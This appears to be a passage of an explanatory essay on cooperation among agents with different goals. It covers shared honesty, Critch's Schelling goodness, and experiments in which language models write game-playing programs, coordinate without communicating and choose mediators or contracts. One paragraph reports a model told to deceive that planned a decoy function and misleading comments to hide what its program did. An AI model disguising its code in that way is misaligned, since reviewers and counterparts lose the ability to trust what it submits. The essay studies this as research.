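### Whether shared honesty is a separate explanation

In some small towns, farmers sell eggs from unattended stalls with honesty boxes, where buyers leave the money. The farmer and the buyer want different things, but the farmer trusts the buyer to pay. The participant who discussed dictatorship with Dai attributed this trust to shared *procedural values*, which concern how to behave rather than what to achieve.

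Dai replied that ordinary game theory already explains it. As with the neighbours' drains, even a small chance of being seen can deter cheating, because a thief would lose a reputation worth far more than a box of eggs. Dai accepted that people can't work this out every time and may rely on habit, which could explain why someone pays even when everyone else has left town. But he didn't think such habits would tell us much about decisions with very large stakes.

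The other participant objected that "stored" suggests each person once worked out that honesty pays. Groups instead instil honesty in their members, much as training shapes a learning system, and members may never work out whether it pays. On this view, game theory is a poor tool for studying groups because it derives each member's strategy from that member's final goals.

The two accounts predict the same behaviour as long as someone might be watching. They differ when a theft is worth a great deal and certain to go unnoticed, and neither participant offered evidence from such cases. Which account is right also matters for arbiters, because Alice has to watch Bob if his honesty depends on his reputation. If she can tell that he keeps his word even when he could cheat unseen, she can rely on his promise to follow Z without checking on him.

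### Moral verdicts as focal points

Agents might also agree about right and wrong without having the same goals. Andrew Critch explores this in *Schelling Goodness, and Shared Morality as a Goal* (2026). He imagines asking each member of a population separately whether some kind of behaviour is good or bad. They all know that everyone is trying to give the most common answer. The answer most of them would give is the population's *Schelling answer*. Critch is mainly interested in a population made up of every kind of intelligent civilisation.

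The verdicts are meant to hold only with all else equal. "Lying is bad" means that a lie counts against a plan, even if the plan is still worth carrying out. Critch's main example is stealing, which he defines roughly as taking resources from an agent without permission, in a way that upsets expectations about who controls what. His argument has four steps:

1. It is easy to imagine a civilisation with a norm against stealing, because any complex organisation needs to know which resources it can rely on.
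2. It is hard to imagine one that openly holds stealing to be good, because its members would have to spend so much on guarding what they had.
3. Very different minds could notice this contrast, since the argument is short and general.
4. Each respondent expects the others to notice it too, so "bad" becomes the focal answer.

Critch adds that large groups can be easier to predict than individuals. Suppose strangers are trying to meet in Paris, and each independently goes to the Eiffel Tower with probability 0.6. In a group of 11, a majority would go there about 75% of the time, and in a group of 101, about 98% of the time. In his view, more people take part when they can be confident about what the group will do, which increases confidence further. But a larger group doesn't help two particular strangers find each other unless it also changes what each of them does.

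The focal answer also depends on the population. One reader who had lived in Paris would have gone to the square in front of Notre-Dame. Another thought the Empire State Building was a better place than Grand Central to meet an arbitrary person in New York, because tourists have heard of it.

Agents can recognise the focal answer without holding the value. Critch recalls communities where everyone would have given "bad" as the expected answer about premarital sex, although most people were having it. A civilisation could likewise know that "stealing is bad" is the expected answer and steal anyway. Schelling goodness could therefore help parties agree on what counts as a breach, but they would still need a reason to comply.

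#### The objection about framing

One reader objected that the result depends on the question's wording. A civilisation that robs outsiders might agree that "bad" is the expected answer about stealing in general, but consider the question unnatural. If it asked about insiders and outsiders separately, the answers might be that stealing from insiders is bad and stealing from outsiders is good.

Critch agreed that splitting questions up is worthwhile, but denied that the second answer would be "good". He argued that groups belong to larger systems, which also gain from trade and suffer from conflict, so stealing between groups is ordinary stealing on a larger scale and the original argument still applies. He conceded that stealing from outsiders might still be considered better than stealing from insiders, and that some human groups would be expected to give the answer the reader described.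 The reader found the argument about scale plausible but noted that laws are harder to enforce between large groups.

Dai questioned the choice of stealing as the topic. He said that he often shuts down AI coding agents that have gone wrong and takes back their resources, and that stealing might never arise as a moral question in a civilisation whose agents all serve one central intelligence. Critch replied that he had reached the topic by studying the boundaries agents need in order to persist, and that everyone in the thought experiment is, by stipulation, answering the same question.

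The objection still applies most strongly to that stipulation. Critch's reply gives a reason to expect the same verdict about insiders and outsiders, but real parties would first have to agree on the question and the definitions. If they prefer different wordings because each wording's verdict would favour a different side, they face another version of the pub game.

A Schelling answer can also exist but be of little use. Critch says any majority, even 50.1%, is enough to determine one. If 51% of respondents say "bad" and 49% say "good", two of them chosen at random agree only about half the time. A speaker in *Dialogue*, a debate about whether there is a natural concept of good, thinks that neither people nor language models have found such a concept, and that human morals fail badly outside familiar situations. If that speaker is right, agreement is least likely between parties who have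 little in common.

Even a clear answer about stealing wouldn't tell Alice and Bob which pub to choose, since neither choice involves theft. The table compares the main ways such parties could cooperate.

| Basis for cooperation | What it assumes | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Shared values | The parties have the same utility function and prior, and know this about each other | Several plans are equally good and nothing singles one out, or the parties can't confirm each other's values |
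| Merged values | The parties agree on weights, can inspect the successor and hand over everything they own | They dispute the weights, one holds assets back, or the weights stay fixed although their beliefs differ |
| Program equilibrium | Each party can read the program that the other will actually run | The programs aim at different outcomes, or a party can change its program unseen |
| Focal arbiter | The parties expect each other to choose the same arbiter, predict its advice alike and have reason to follow it | Each has a different candidate, they misread the advice, or one party binds itself to something else first |

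## What AI agents do in experiments

Theorists wrote FairBot and the other programs for the Prisoner's Dilemma by hand, with a particular outcome in mind. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, can now write such programs, so researchers can study what the models submit when nobody has specified the outcome.

### Programs written by language models

In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) first tested whether models understand this kind of code. They took 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public library and asked models whether each one would cooperate in all of ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after they removed comments and informative class names. It still scored 84% when they replaced nearly every name in the code with a random string,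 so it wasn't just recognising labels like "tit for tat". Models made more mistakes on strategies that randomise.

In the main experiment, two copies of a single model, Kimi K2, competed by writing Python programs. Each run had ten stages. In every stage, both copies wrote a program, and the two programs played ten rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. In each round, a program scored 3 if both cooperated, 1 if both defected, 5 if it alone defected and 0 if it alone cooperated. The programs could read each other's current code while they ran. Between stages, each copy saw the other's last program and the results so far.

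The researchers told some copies to maximise their score, others to do so as cooperatively as possible, and others to use deception where it helped. All three kinds did best against a cooperative partner. The cooperative copies lost only a moderate amount to the other two kinds, and the deceptive ones did not score much higher than their opponents. These comparisons use payoffs because the researchers don't report how often the programs cooperated in the main experiment.

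Over the ten stages, the programs became simpler and settled on variants of tit for tat. They used the other program's code most in the first stage, and much less afterwards, when they relied on the history of moves. The copies kept responding to each other, though mostly by rewriting their programs between stages. Another model, acting as a judge, classed only about 10% of the later programs as unrelated to the opponent's previous one.

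In a program equilibrium, by contrast, the program itself responds to the code it faces. These programs had little need to read code, because ten rounds of play give tit for tat enough history to respond to. Reading code would have helped most in the final round. Two tit-for-tat programs earn 30 points each, but one that defects in the last round gets 32, and a program could deter this only by finding the planned defection in the other's code. A one-round Prisoner's Dilemma would be a harder and more relevant test. Both programs also had full access to each other's code, so the experiment did not test the partial transparency that Duclaux and colleagues simulated with a fixed set of programs.

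In the study's second, less familiar game, two players move around a small grid and collect coins of two colours. A player gains 1 point for taking any coin and loses 2 points when the other player takes a coin of their colour. In this game, the programs grew more complex over most of the run.

In one case, a copy with the deceptive instruction worked out that its opponent chose coins by a fixed rule, and wrote a program that predicted the opponent's next step before making its own move. Its written plan called for a decoy function and misleading comments to make the program look simpler than it was, but the program it submitted contained neither. The submitted program looks a little like Oesterheld's simulating program, except that it ran a version of the rule from the opponent's previous program instead of the opponent's current code. The opponent could therefore have made the prediction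 fail by changing its rule.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also simulated populations in which more successful kinds of copy became more common. In the coin game, plain score-maximisers took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the cooperative and the deceptive copies could each form a stable population. The researchers call such results approximate program equilibria, but their test is much weaker than Tennenholtz's definition because it compares only three instructions instead of every possible program.

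#### Cooperating with similar code

In a smaller test that comes closer to the theory, two copies of another model, DeepSeek-V3, separately wrote programs meant to cooperate with similar code. These were a looser version of the same-text program. In ten runs of twenty rounds, the programs cooperated on 85.5% of moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again in 305 of 306 cases, although nobody had coordinated their text.

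The instructions also suggested cooperating at first and using tit for tat when in doubt. Two programs that did only that would produce much the same pattern without comparing any code. The test also didn't include a dissimilar program that the tested programs should have refused to cooperate with.

Unlike FairBot, none of these programs proved anything about its opponent. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using a language model as an approximate interpreter instead, so that a policy can respond to what the other side's code seems to mean. This is easier than finding a proof, but it gives up FairBot's guarantee against being exploited.

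The loss may be tolerable if mistakes are rare. Suppose Bob's program uses a model to predict whether Alice's program will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperates if the model predicts that it will. If the model is wrong 12% of the time, Alice expects 0.88 × 2 = 1.76 from cooperating and 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 3 = 1.24 from defecting. Cooperating is better for her as long as the error rate is below 25%. But Alice chooses which program to submit, so the relevant error rate is the one for the most misleading program she can write, which could be far above the average.

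### Focal points without communication

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026) ran the most direct test of focal points in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*. They gave more than 20 models the questions that Bardsley and colleagues had put to people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each question lists a few options, such as four capital cities and Mannheim. Aharon and colleagues shuffled the options so that a model couldn't reliably match another by always choosing, say, the first.

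The score is the chance that two randomly chosen answers match, multiplied by the number of options. Random choice gives a score of about 1, and perfect agreement on one of five options gives 5. The table compares people with two families of models, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Models are matched only within their own family.

| Task | People | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amsterdam, free choice | 1.12 | 2.02 | 1.77 |
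| Amsterdam, trying to match | 1.85 | 2.24 | 1.92 |
| Nottingham, free choice | 1.20 | 2.21 | 1.99 |
| Nottingham, trying to match | 2.18 | 2.50 | 2.14 |

The models appear to match each other's answers at least as well as people do, but they agreed almost as often when they had no reason to agree. On the Nottingham questions, trying to match raised the score by 0.98 for people, 0.29 for Llama and 0.15 for Qwen. Much of the models' agreement seems to come from similar habits. When Aharon and colleagues compared people with a mixture of Llama, Qwen and OpenAI models, people clearly did better on these questions.

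One question listed Colorado, Florida, Louisiana, Nevada and Ontario. People trying to match each other mostly chose Florida, whereas models tended to choose whichever option came first, even though the order varied. When the researchers encouraged the models to choose the option most different from the others, they nearly always chose Ontario, the only one outside the United States. The models then scored 2.86, almost the same as the human score of 2.88, but they had settled on a different place from the people. A model and a person could therefore fail to match each other even if each coordinates well with its own kind.

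Another question listed the years 1978, 1979, 1980, 1981 and 2000. People most often chose 2000 when guessing what a partner would choose. Many models chose a different odd one out, 1979, apparently because it is the only prime number on the list.

Telling the models that they and their partner came from Nottingham, and should choose accordingly, raised the mixed group's score above the human score. This instruction works like a shared culture, but somebody has to supply it to both sides. Longer reasoning did not reliably help. OpenAI's larger open model often gave elaborate arguments and ended by choosing the first option in a shuffled list.

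#### When the payoffs conflict

Aharon and colleagues studied conflicting interests using a game with discs on a board, similar to the disc experiments with people. Each player assigns every disc to one of the two players. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disc's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of that value. The researchers matched the models' choices with those students had made in an earlier study.

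| OpenAI model and instruction | Model's average payoff | Human partner's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller, no extra instruction | 28.5 | 18.8 |
| Larger, no extra instruction | 28.5 | 32.0 |
| Larger, maximise your own payoff | 27.3 | 31.5 |
| Larger, maximise the joint payoff | 29.1 | 32.9 |

The larger model behaved much like a simple rule that gives each disc to the nearer player. It earned no more than the smaller model, but its partners earned far more than the smaller model's partners. Telling it to be greedy slightly lowered its payoff, as one would expect when demanding more mainly causes disagreements.

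This gives some support to Schelling's view that a cue can settle a conflict, but the conflict is mild. The players have several discs to divide, so both can get something, whereas in the pub game one friend has to accept the worse outcome. There is little evidence on that harder case. A benchmark called MLGym includes a version of the pub game, but its models have no expectations to meet because, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner note, their opponents move at random.

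Aharon and colleagues also asked models to use maps to predict where 65 missing hikers had been found. Encouraging the models to choose a prominent place reduced the average error by only 11 metres overall. In 36 cases that another model had classed as involving a prominent place, the average error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. The classifying model had seen where the hikers were found, so a search team couldn't make the same selection in advance. A lost hiker may not be trying to coordinate with anyone, so this is more a test of prediction than of focal points.

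### Mediators and contracts

Experiments with mediators began with simpler learning systems. Ivanov, Zisman and Chernyshev (2023), in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents by trial and error alongside a mediator that was also learning. At regular intervals, each agent could act for itself or let the mediator act for it. When the researchers trained the mediator only to maximise the total payoff of the agents it acted for, some agents refused to use it.

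A three-player game illustrates one reason. If all three players contribute to a common project, each gets 1.5. If two contribute, they get 1 each and the third gets 2. If nobody contributes, each gets 1. When two players have joined a mediator and the third stays out, the two members get 1 each whether or not the mediator contributes for them, so a mediator that cares only about their total has no reason to stop contributing. If it continues, the third player gets 2 by staying out and 1.5 by joining. To make joining worthwhile, the mediator has to stop contributing if anyone refuses to join.

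Ivanov and colleagues solved the problem by adding the agents' incentives to the mediator's training. They also found that the mediator became more powerful when agents had to commit for longer at a time, which left them fewer chances to withdraw when cheating became attractive.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared mediators with other mechanisms, using language models as the players. Six versions of models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Alibaba were paired in every combination and told to maximise their own points. They played the Prisoner's Dilemma with the standard payoffs used here, the three-player game above, the Traveler's Dilemma and the Trust Game. Without any mechanism, nearly all the models defected nearly all the time.

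The researchers then changed the game in several ways:

- Repetition gave each pair an 80% chance of another round after every round.
- Reputation changed the partners each round but showed each player the partner's record.
- A mediator could act for any players who delegated to it, following a plan that everyone had seen.
- A contract made players pay one another depending on their actions.

Requiring a lone defector to pay the other player can make cooperation the dominant choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma. With a payment of 1.5, defecting against a cooperator yields 1.5 instead of 3, and cooperating against a defector yields 1.5 instead of 0. This requires transferable payoffs and someone to enforce the payment.

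The table puts all the mechanisms on one scale, where 0 is what players get if everyone defects and 1 is what they get if everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results from simulated populations where the more successful models became more common.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's Dilemma, average points | All four games, scaled | Scaled, after successful models spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.10 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
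| Reputation, including partners' past partners | 1.36 | 0.23 | – |
| Reputation, partner's own record only | 1.41 | 0.32 | – |
| Repetition | 1.77 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediator | 1.83 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contract | 1.84 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Theory doesn't predict these differences. Tewolde and colleagues show that repetition, the fuller kind of reputation, mediators and contracts can all sustain full cooperation in equilibrium. Universal defection is also an equilibrium under each, so the models still had to find the cooperative one. They found it most easily when a mediator or contract specified it. Reputation worked poorly, partly because the models cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

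The ranking of mechanisms varies by game. Mediators and contracts did about equally well in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and repetition did best in the Trust Game. In an additional Stag Hunt, where the highest possible average was 5, players got 3.7 without a mechanism, 4.3 with contracts, 4.7 with mediators and almost 5 with reputation. Contracts add payments that stag hunters don't need, and the two weakest models often failed to hunt stag even with contracts. Each combination of models, game and mechanism ran only three times, so averages over many combinations are more reliable than any single result.

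#### How the models chose a mechanism

The players proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, one each, then voted for the proposals they approved of, with ties settled by a random draw. In most games, between 70% and 90% of votes produced at least one proposal that everyone approved. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Trust Game, 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators made it an equilibrium for everyone to delegate. One good proposal was often enough, because the other players could vote for it.

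This is the closest any of these experiments comes to choosing a shared arbiter, but the choice is easy because each game has an obvious cooperative outcome that everyone prefers to mutual defection. The researchers also supplied the voting procedure, which other parties would first have to agree on. If Alice and Bob used it for their two candidates, each would presumably approve only their own, and the random draw would pick one. With the candidates described earlier, each friend would average 15, the same as with a coin flip.

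Contracts also divided the gains unevenly, so one member can do badly even when the group's average is high. In the three-player game, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 0.85 under contracts, less than the 1 it would have got if everyone had defected, while the Qwen model averaged 1.78. Claude's result varied widely between runs, and the researchers suggest that Claude was sometimes too generous.

### A language model as the arbiter

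A language model could serve as the shared arbiter. Alice and Bob could each consult the same version of a model, and if they couldn't communicate, each could run a copy to find out what it would advise. None of these experiments tests that arrangement. In *CoopEval*, models designed the mediators, but the mediators were fixed plans that required no later judgment.

The focal-point experiments suggest one practical problem. If a model tends to favour the first option it reads, Alice will list the Xavier first and Bob the Yggdrasil. They would have to agree on the exact wording of the question, or ask it in both orders and flip a coin when the answers differ.

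### How far the results carry

Two copies of one model may cooperate because they reason alike, without any commitment holding them to it. This is a particular problem for the experiments with Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, where the same model always wrote both programs. *CoopEval*'s results are less open to this explanation because models from four developers played one another. It also paired models with themselves, and the newer models still defected when there was no mechanism.

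The models' training data also includes material about these games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the models did best in the Prisoner's Dilemma partly because it is so common in that data, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner raise the same concern about the programs their models wrote. Shared training data can help models coordinate, since two models that have both been trained on descriptions of tit for tat have an obvious program to choose. But it helps much less in an unfamiliar negotiation, where the options have no standard names and each side may describe them differently.

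Developers have since replaced many of these models, and behaviour can change a lot between generations. In *CoopEval*, the older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most games without any mechanism, while the newer models almost never did.
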